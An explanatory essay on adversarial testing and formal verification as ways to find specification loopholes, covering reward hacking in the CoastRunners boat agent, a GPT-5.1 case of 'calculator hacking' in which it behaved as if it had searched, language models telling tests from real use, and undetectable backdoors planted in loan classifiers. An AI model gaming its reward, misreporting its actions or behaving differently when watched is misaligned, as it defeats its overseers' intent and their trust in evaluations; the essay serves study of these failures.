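# Adversarial testing and formal verification as ways to find specification loopholes in deployed AI systems

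## Specifications, loopholes, tests and proofs

A specification is a written, checkable statement of what a system must do. It may be a logical formula, a suite of software tests, a legal threshold or a reward function (the rule that awards points to an AI agent in training). A specification loophole is behaviour that satisfies the specification but defeats its writers' purpose. Engineers use two main methods to look for faults before a system does harm. Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for inputs, strategies or situations in which the system behaves badly. Red teaming is a form of adversarial testing in which people or models play the attacker. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies a specification for every input in a stated range.

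Adversarial testing and formal verification have mostly been used to catch systems that break their specifications. When there is a loophole, the system meets its specification, but the specification itself is wrong. The research agenda in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scalable methods for discovering specification loopholes. It places them under specifying and validating behaviour, separately from verifying that a system meets its specification. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) made the same distinction, using the question "Did I build the system right?" for verification and "Did I build the right system?" for validity.

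### Intent, specification, model, deployed system

Intent is what the people who wrote a requirement wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. The specification is the part of that intent they wrote down in checkable form. The system model is the mathematical description that a proof is about, covering the program or neural network and usually some assumptions about its surroundings. The deployed system is what runs on real hardware with real users.

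There are three gaps between intent, specification, system model and deployed system. The specification gap is between intent and specification, and every loophole is an instance of it. The conformance gap is between the specification and the system model, and a proof can close it completely. The model gap is between the system model and the deployed system, and a proof about the model holds for the deployed system only as far as the model is accurate. Adversarial testing of the deployed system avoids the model gap, but testing in a simulator does not, because a simulator is also a model.

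The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made most of this argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He recalls that on 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Smith argues that there was no reason to expect a correctness proof to reveal this problem, because the designers' model of the world left out the moon. He wanted his colleagues to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", meaning that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree.

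Current work on AI-written code runs into the same limits. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) turned 500 real software issues into formally verified tasks and described three limits of their guarantee. They write that no guarantee can establish that a specification matches an informal intent. The other two limits fall in the model gap. Axioms stand in for the existing code that a fix calls, and an implementation in the verifier's own language stands in for the Python patch that actually runs. Because the proof does not cover the Python patch itself, they tested an executable version of each implementation against the real patched function on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

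Intent is the hardest of the four to define because it often belongs to several people. Smith imagines a public that wants peace, a president who takes that to mean a strong defence, and so on down to a technician who must write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. If "correct" means doing what someone intended, a program's correctness can depend heavily on whose intent is used.

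One response is to separate the question of whether a specification is right from the work of proving that a system meets it. In a debate introduced by Denning (1989) in *Teaching Computing Science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the specification a firewall between two problems. The "pleasantness problem" is whether a machine that meets the specification is the machine we would like to have, which he assigned to psychology and experiment. The "correctness problem" is how to design a machine that meets the specification, which he assigned to symbol manipulation. Dijkstra was replying to critics of his earlier claim that a programmer's task is to prove that a program meets its formal specification. One of them, the computer scientist Terry Winograd, had objected that this claim presupposes that someone else has already done all the hard work by producing a suitable specification.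 The firewall treats that work as a separate problem, but proofs do not help solve it.

### Loopholes and violations

Let x be a single case, which, depending on the system, could be an input with its output, a whole run of an agent, or a batch of decisions. Let S(x) be the specification's verdict on x, and let I(x) be the verdict its writers would give if they looked at x with their purpose in mind. A loophole is a case with S(x) = pass and I(x) = fail. A violation is any case with S(x) = fail.

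| | I(x) = pass | I(x) = fail |
|---|---|---|
| S(x) = pass | wanted behaviour | loophole |
| S(x) = fail | violation of an over-strict specification | violation the writers also object to |

Smith's example of a loophole is a program for factoring numbers, which must take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is valid, and the program will return 1 and C for every C. The programmer then adds the condition that neither A nor B may equal 1, and a new version returns −1 and −14. An example for the over-strict cell of the table is a refrigerator that must hold between 3 and 6 degrees. It breaks its specification when a customer plugs in a toaster and puts it inside, though nobody would call the refrigerator faulty.

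The best-known safety example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that researchers trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

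If the specification for this agent had required an average score at least as high as a human's, the circling boat would have passed easily, and a proof that it would always pass could well be valid. Training had not gone wrong in the ordinary sense either. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets changed the optimal policy, i.e. the behaviour that earns the most reward, to going in circles. A more capable learner with the same reward would have no reason to do anything else.

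### What each method returns

An adversarial tester needs an oracle, which decides whether an observed behaviour counts as a failure. The oracle can be a formula, a crash detector, a second program or a person. The tester generates cases, runs the system on them, and passes the results to the oracle. The test either finds a counterexample, which is a concrete case that shows a claimed property to be false, or finds none.

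A counterexample proves that a system can fail, but a test that finds no failures is much harder to interpret, and its value depends on how hard the tester looked. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) reports that directed search found failures of trained agents in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. It also describes image classifiers that appeared robust against weak attacks but had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. In 1989, Dijkstra repeated his two-decade-old point that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Even so, when tests find no failures, statistics can sometimes put a bound on how often failures occur.

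Formal verification can return a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown". A sound verifier never declares a false property true, so its proofs are trustworthy. A complete verifier can prove every true property in its scope, given enough time. Practical tools often give up completeness. Kohli and colleagues describe their method for neural networks as sound but incomplete. The method computes an outer bound on the worst violation, and if that bound is too loose, it cannot prove the property even when the property holds. An "unknown" result is therefore not evidence that the system is faulty or that it nearly passed.

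Some authors also apply the terms "sound" and "complete" to specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid programs and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. Ma and colleagues use the terms the same way. If a specification is incomplete in this sense, a sound verifier can correctly prove that an incorrect program satisfies it.

### Why a loophole needs a second standard

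Neither testing nor proof can reveal a loophole when the specification S is the only standard, because neither evaluates I(x). A tester using S as the oracle reports x only if S(x) = fail. At a loophole S(x) = pass, so the tester never reports it, even with more computing power, a cleverer attacker or a search of every case. A proof establishes that S(x) = pass for every x in range, but I(x) = fail may still hold for any number of those cases. If the verifier returns a counterexample instead, it has found a violation of S, not a loophole.

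*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a requirement to sort a list, paired with a specification that demands only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies that specification. The paper's test set includes 182 deliberately damaged pairs of requirement and contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 still pass verification. The makers of the underlying benchmark designed the pairs to pass, so the figure doesn't estimate how often such errors occur in practice, but it does confirm that the verifier doesn't detect them.

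To find a loophole, someone has to apply a second standard, J, and look for cases where S(x) = pass and J(x) = fail. Human judgement is the most direct choice. Lahiri argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, and he describes a tool, TiCoder, that collects this judgement with little effort. Given a request to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder prompts the user to say whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. The user answers no, which rules out every candidate program that keeps duplicates.

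An independently written specification can also reveal loopholes, because it provides a second description of the task. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for their software issues, and about a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still had counterexamples to the formal specification. Here the test suite was S and the formula was J, so formal verification caught what testing missed, the reverse of the usual picture.

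The remaining option is to look for a rival implementation, a second program that meets the same specification as the original but returns a different output on some valid input. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. In one case, a method computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462. A rival that always returns 0 also passes verification. The specification is weak because it accepts programs whose outputs differ from those of the intended program.

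A weak specification does not necessarily have a loophole. For example, a specification for factoring 14 can rightly accept both "2 and 7" and "7 and 2". *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) accordingly treats intent as a set of acceptable programs. A formal specification should accept all of them and may accept others, but the prompt and the specification are not enough to check whether those others are wanted. A rival implementation therefore provides only a candidate loophole, and a person still has to judge whether it is bad.

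The choice of J also decides which method can be used. When J is a formula, a verifier can search the whole range for a case that passes S and fails J, or prove that there is none. This finds loopholes only relative to J, which may have loopholes of its own. When J is a person, they can judge only the cases they are shown, so loopholes have to be found by testing. J can also miss the same cases as S. Smith's corrected factoring specification would have caught 1 and 14 but not −1 and −14. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) grades safety specifications on a scale whose Level 7 completely encodes everything humans might want, in all contexts. S and I would coincide at that level, leaving no loopholes, but nobody has written such a specification.

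### A fairness rule with a loophole

Fairness requirements are a useful test bed because many of them are simple arithmetic. Group fairness compares outcomes between groups, such as the rates at which a lender approves men and women. Individual fairness requires that similar applicants get similar decisions. One strict version requires the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex.

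The impact ratio is the rate at which one group receives the favourable decision, divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from American hiring guidelines, and the lending example below uses only its arithmetic. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ across groups, not a separate theory of discrimination.

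The guidelines' legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, and final action is projected for November 2026. The ratio remains a convenient specification to study whatever happens to the guidelines.

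Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from each of four subgroups and approves them at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% (50 of 500) | 90% (450 of 500) | 50% |
| Group B | 70% (350 of 500) | 10% (50 of 500) | 40% |
| Both groups | 40% | 50% | |

The impact ratio is 40/50 = 0.8 both by group and by sex, so the lender meets the four-fifths rule on each. Yet it approves women in group A nine times as often as men in group A or women in group B. An auditor who tests the lender's decisions against the rule will find no violation, and a verifier could correctly prove compliance for this pool of applicants.

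Raising the threshold does not help, because each impact ratio depends only on totals across a row or a column, and very different subgroup approval rates can produce the same totals. If the system approves all women and no men in group A, and all men and no women in group B, every rate in the margins of the table becomes 50%. Both impact ratios are then 1.0, even though two of the four subgroups get no loans.

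A second standard, which applies the same ratio to the four subgroups, exposes the original case because the lowest ratio is 10/90, or about 0.11. Individual fairness might expose it too, but the approval rates alone cannot settle that because they do not show whether applicants in different subgroups had similar finances. Whether the case is a loophole depends on what the people who wrote the rule wanted. It is one if they meant to protect women in group B as well as women in general and group B in general.

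## Theory: what passing adversarial tests can guarantee

Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 of a lender's decisions at random, and an experienced loan officer reviews each one and finds nothing wrong. Because the auditor picked the cases at random, this result puts an upper limit on how often the lender's system fails, though it doesn't prove that the system never fails.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that the system fails on a random case from its normal use. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high failure rate. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains:

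p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the auditor's 1,000 cases, the limit is 0.3%. In medicine this approximation is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

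A limit of 0.3% is not very reassuring for a system with many users, since it allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Stronger claims need far more tests:

| Claimed failure rate (at most) | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Reviewing time at one minute per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 50,000 hours |

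If one failure turns up along the way, the last claim needs about 4.7 million tests instead of 3 million.

The bound covers only the failures that the oracle detects. If the loan officer notices half of all bad decisions, the bound doubles to 0.6%. If the oracle is the specification itself, passing every test is compatible with any rate of loopholes, including 100%.

The test cases also have to resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to meet this condition by taking de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having a newer model write the next reply. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared them with the rates after release. Across 60 such comparisons, the predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (r =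 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4 the method was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, and its worst prediction was off by a factor of 21 (1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations predicted, 35.2 observed). Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the live one. The zero-failure bound allows for bad luck in the choice of cases, but not for such differences.

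Language models can also often tell a test from real use, and may behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real traffic. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

### When somebody chooses the cases

The rate p is an average over ordinary use, but an attacker has no reason to stick to ordinary use. If the lender's system wrongly approves one application in ten million because of a quirk in how it reads addresses, a million random tests will probably miss the quirk. But an applicant who learns about it can exploit it in every application and be wrongly approved each time.

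In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot point out that a tester who finds n inputs that cause failure knows that at least n exist, whereas security requires knowing that at most n exist. The zero-failure bound gives an upper limit, but only on the failure rate for random cases.

Training an AI agent is another way of choosing cases. Before training the boat-racing agent, OpenAI's researchers could have compared scores with finishing positions over a thousand races between human players, but those races would not have revealed the problem if no human circled the lagoon. The learning algorithm tried many strategies and kept the ones that scored well, so it could find circling however rare it was among humans.

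Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability ε, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, the chance is 63%. The same system has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests without a failure. If ε is 0.3%, the 95% upper confidence bound after 1,000 tests without a failure, the attacker's chance rises to 95%.

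Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how repeating a request affects the chance of getting a harmful answer from five fairly small open-weight language models. They used 313 harmful requests, none disguised to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

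Part of this increase could come from the oracle, which was a language model. An oracle that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. Such errors probably don't explain the Llama result, since the same oracle flagged far fewer of Olmo's requests, but anyone testing for very rare failures needs an oracle whose errors are even rarer.

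Wording also affects the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of the 25 paraphrases. Users can therefore encounter a far higher failure rate than the tested one without intending an attack.

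### Targeted search

Rare failures take many random tests to find, so adversarial testers usually search for them, using the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. Kohli and colleagues found that this can reduce days of testing to minutes for trained agents. But a search that finds nothing doesn't produce a failure rate. If an automated attacker tries 1,000 prompts without success, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the prompts aren't independent samples of what users do and may all be variations on one ineffective attack.

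*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) gives an example of why a test that finds no failures is hard to interpret. The study used small language models and outputs whose true probabilities were known and lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, methods that search through possible inputs often found none that triggered the output, and so estimated its probability as zero.

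Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimizer may miss real failures because it searched the wrong kind of input or got stuck, and may also find failures too rare ever to come up in practice.

It is possible to recover a rate from a targeted search, but only by working out how strongly the search favoured failures and correcting for it. One way to do this is importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer x by

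(probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the altered model)

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Averaging these values over all the samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, gives an estimate of the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually include no such failures. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original can.

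Another approach estimates the probability of a rare failure by splitting it into stages. Suppose 10% of random prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a much longer one, and so on for six stages. The probability of passing all six is then 0.1^6, or one in a million, but each stage only requires estimating a one-in-ten probability. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often twelve language models produce excessively long text, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. The method needs no access to a model's internals. However, their prompts came from an artificial distribution over strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment.

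Splitting also needs a score that rises as the system gets closer to failing. The length of an answer works well as the score when the failure is runaway text, but there is no such score for a loophole that nobody has thought of.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer might test a system on a thousand queries and then release it to face millions. Williams and colleagues note that even simulating 1 million conversations with their method would be unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing such a failure is about 10%.

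Jones and colleagues tried to use the failures that tests can measure to predict rarer ones. For each test query, they estimated an "elicitation probability", the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the bad behaviour. This probability can be positive even when every answer so far has been harmless, so tests that found no failures can still provide information about future failures.

Jones and colleagues then looked at how the riskiest query's elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows. This probability can be written as 10^−k. Drawing on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, they assumed that k shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. If the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4, then k has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues,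 k falls to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000, where the riskiest query would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. In practice, they fitted the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

The main experiments used Claude models from 2024 and requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large.

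These results depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. The simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers, and no experiment extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Most of the forecasts also concerned the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which Angell and colleagues criticise as a hand-made proxy. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would pass 50%. That is encouraging for failures somebody can already describe, but forecasting a loophole this way would require knowing what it looks like first.

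### Planted behaviour that queries can't find

Some failures can't be found with any practical amount of querying. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this for a model with a malicious trainer in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier and checks its accuracy on applications that the company hasn't seen. The classifier passes, but the company has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It can then sell this service to applicants. If the bank's specification is accuracy on unseen applications, the backdoor is a loophole in that specification.

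The construction uses digital signatures. The company creates a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures. It builds the checking procedure into the classifier, which treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as an honest classifier. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature is computationally infeasible, and therefore so is finding any application on which the two classifiers differ.

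The theorem applies to every training procedure, assuming one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography relies on their existence, though nobody has proved it.

Someone who can inspect the network might still notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction, for networks that learn from random features. No efficient test can detect it, even with full access to the weights and training data, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

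The zero-failure bound is still valid here. Ordinary applicants almost never submit a valid signature by accident, so the failure rate in ordinary use is close to zero, and the harm comes from whoever holds the key. The theorem is about deliberate sabotage and gives no reason to think that accidental loopholes are equally well hidden. A dishonest provider has simpler ways to pass a fairness audit, such as showing the auditor different answers from the ones customers get.

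A bank can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the classifier's outputs, which cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and a company that expects the defence can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

### Reusing a test set

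A clean result becomes less informative when developers keep using the same tests. Suppose they build 20 versions of a system, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, and the versions fail on unrelated cases. Each version has a 5% chance of passing a fixed set of 1,000 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers who release that version and report only its clean run will claim more confidence than the result justifies.

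Developers usually also see which tests failed and fix those cases, which makes the problem worse. In the extreme, a program could store the correct answers to all 1,000 tests and fail on every other input. The test set would then be serving as the specification, and the program would be exploiting a loophole in it.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied the same problem in statistics, where analysts check their conclusions against a "holdout" set of data. They warn that analysts who choose each new analysis in light of earlier results can easily overfit to the holdout itself, and they propose a way to reuse it safely. As *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains, the mechanism compares a hypothesis's results on the analyst's own data and on the holdout. The analyst receives only the result from their own data unless the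 two differ, in which case they receive a noisy version of the holdout result, which leaks a little information.

The number of bad hypotheses that a reusable holdout can handle therefore grows only with the square of its size. Ignoring constants, a holdout of 1,000 cases could handle about a million. That is enough for a team of people, but a training algorithm can easily make more than a million queries.

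Fresh cases avoid the problem. A company with live traffic can sample new conversations for every release, but outside testers mostly can't. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average prediction error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A public collection is also fixed, so developers can end up training on it.

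### What testing has in its favour

Tests can run on the deployed system, which avoids the model gap, and a confirmed failure is conclusive without any assumptions about probability distributions.

An oracle also doesn't need a complete list of failures in advance. Nobody had written a rule against circling in a lagoon, but anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't racing. In a more recent example, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking", GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had carried out a search. OpenAI wasn't tracking this new kind of misbehaviour at the time. The researchers later detected it by running an open-ended automated audit on simulated conversations, so the same audit could have revealed it before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew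 about.

Human judgement is the best oracle for unexpected failures, but it is slow. At one minute per case, a reviewer would need about 25 working years to check the 3 million clean tests behind a claim of one failure in a million. In practice, claims that strong need an automated oracle, which may miss the unexpected failures a person would notice.

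## Theory: what a formal proof can guarantee

A formal proof covers every input in its range, including those an attacker would choose and those too rare for any tester to sample. If a lender's verifier proved that no applicant below a certain income can get a loan, no quirk in how the system reads addresses could produce an exception. But a proof does not close the specification gap or the model gap.

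### A proof by hand

Many neural networks use a simple building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing a thousand values of x would find no violation, but x can take infinitely many values, so a proof has to cover whole ranges at once.

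As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, and so does the second. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, and since 2 is more than 1.5, this calculation doesn't prove the property. It doesn't refute it either, because no input gives y = 2, so the answer at this stage is "unknown". The first ReLU reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0, but the calculation allows both to reach 1 at the same x.

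We now split the range at x = 0.5. On the left half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first ReLU returns 0 and the second returns at most 1. On the right half, the second ReLU returns 0 and the first returns at most 1. So y is at most 1 on each half, which proves the property for every x from 0 to 1.

### How verifiers automate the argument

The first calculation is an example of bound propagation. The verifier starts with a range for each input and works out a range for each unit, layer by layer. This takes little more time than running the network, but the ranges tend to get looser with every layer.

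A verifier can get tighter bounds by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. In the example, this makes the first ReLU at most x and the second at most 1 − x. The sum is then at most 1, so the property follows without splitting.

When the bounds are still too loose, branch and bound repeats the splitting automatically. The verifier computes a bound for a region of inputs and sets the region aside if the bound proves the property there. Otherwise it tests a few inputs for a counterexample and, if it finds none, splits the region in two and repeats the process on each part. If the property had been that y is at most 0.9, the left half would have given a bound of 1, which neither proves nor disproves the property, but trying x = 0 would have given y = 1, a counterexample.

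A verifier can also split on ReLUs instead of inputs. A ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning 0. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function whose maximum is easy to compute. This makes the method complete, but n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

Solver-based methods search for an input that breaks the property. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. In the example, the constraints are the range of x, the equation for y, and y > 1.5. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds. The obvious way to encode a ReLU is as a choice between its two states. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the solver may then consider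 every combination of choices.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a solver that postpones these choices. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only when it has to. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes this procedure as a form of branch and bound, where each split creates one subproblem for each state of the ReLU.

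Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input z between −1 and 1 and output a, the constraints are:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ d, a ≤ z + 1 − d

Setting d = 1 forces a = z, and setting d = 0 forces a = 0. The solver then looks for the largest possible y. It usually starts by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. Adding the last two constraints gives 2a ≤ z + 1, the same sloping line as before, so this first step proves the property in the example.

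The choice of method made a large difference in 2017. On eight test problems, two general-purpose SMT solvers solved none and two others solved two each. The optimisation solver Gurobi solved three almost immediately, but timed out whenever it had to split the problem into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### Why no known verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Checking a proposed input is quick because it only requires running the network, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Such an algorithm would also solve thousands of other problems that have had no known fast solution for decades.

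The proof shows how to turn a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r" can all be true at once. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A clause with the values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. "Not r" becomes 1 − r. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the constraint on its output is that the total must be n.

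The network's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so we have to force each one to be exactly 0 or 1. The network from the worked example can do this because it outputs 1 only at x = 0 and x = 1. If we attach a copy of it to every input and require each copy to output 1, the full network has a suitable input exactly when the clauses can all be true at once.

Katz and colleagues use a similar device in their appendix. They compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for some very small ε and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this specification is too weak, because every x from 0 to 1 meets it, including 0.5. Requiring the result to be exactly ε fixes the step, so the theorem still holds.

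NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, but the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the property. Checking one property still took about four and a half days of computing in total and timed out on four of the 45 networks.

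Incomplete methods such as bound propagation stay fast by returning "unknown" in hard cases. Adversarial testing doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a tester who could quickly find a violation whenever one existed would have solved the same NP-complete problem.

A counterexample is also easier for other people to check than a proof that none exists. Confirming a counterexample takes one run of the network, whereas the proof may be a tree of a million cases.

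### What every proof assumes

A proof is useful only if the formal property means the same as the requirement it translates. One ACAS Xu property required that, when an intruder aircraft is distant and much slower, the network never score "clear of conflict" as the worst available advice. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, but the property was too strict. According to Katz and colleagues, the violations later turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

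In this case, the engineers had reason to recheck the property because of the counterexamples. If the property had been too weak, Reluplex would have returned a proof, so specifications that allow too much tend to go unnoticed.

The mathematical model used in a proof also has to match the real system. Proofs about neural networks often treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and rounding errors can invalidate a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips running them.

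Proving most safety properties also requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, a verifier can prove which outputs follow from which inputs, but not whether those outputs hurt anyone.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* shows how to discount a proof for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proven for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The same formula gives the chance of passing n tests in a row, so 1,000 steps with ε = 0.1% again give a lower bound of only 37%. Raising the bound to 99.9% over the same 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million. The evidence for ε will often come from tests, and supporting a rate that low takes about 3 million tests without a failure. The proof is then subject to the same limits as random testing.

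Finally, the software that checks the proof has to be correct. This is usually the easiest assumption to defend, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a fully written-out proof, and people can read a program that short. But many verifiers return only a verdict, without a proof, so anyone relying on the verdict has to trust the whole verifier. Reluplex worked this way in 2017, and Katz and colleagues left independently checkable proofs for future work.

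### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proved that it is usually impossible to write a reward function that is simpler than what people really want but always safe to optimise. Such a function would remove the need to write down the whole of human intent.

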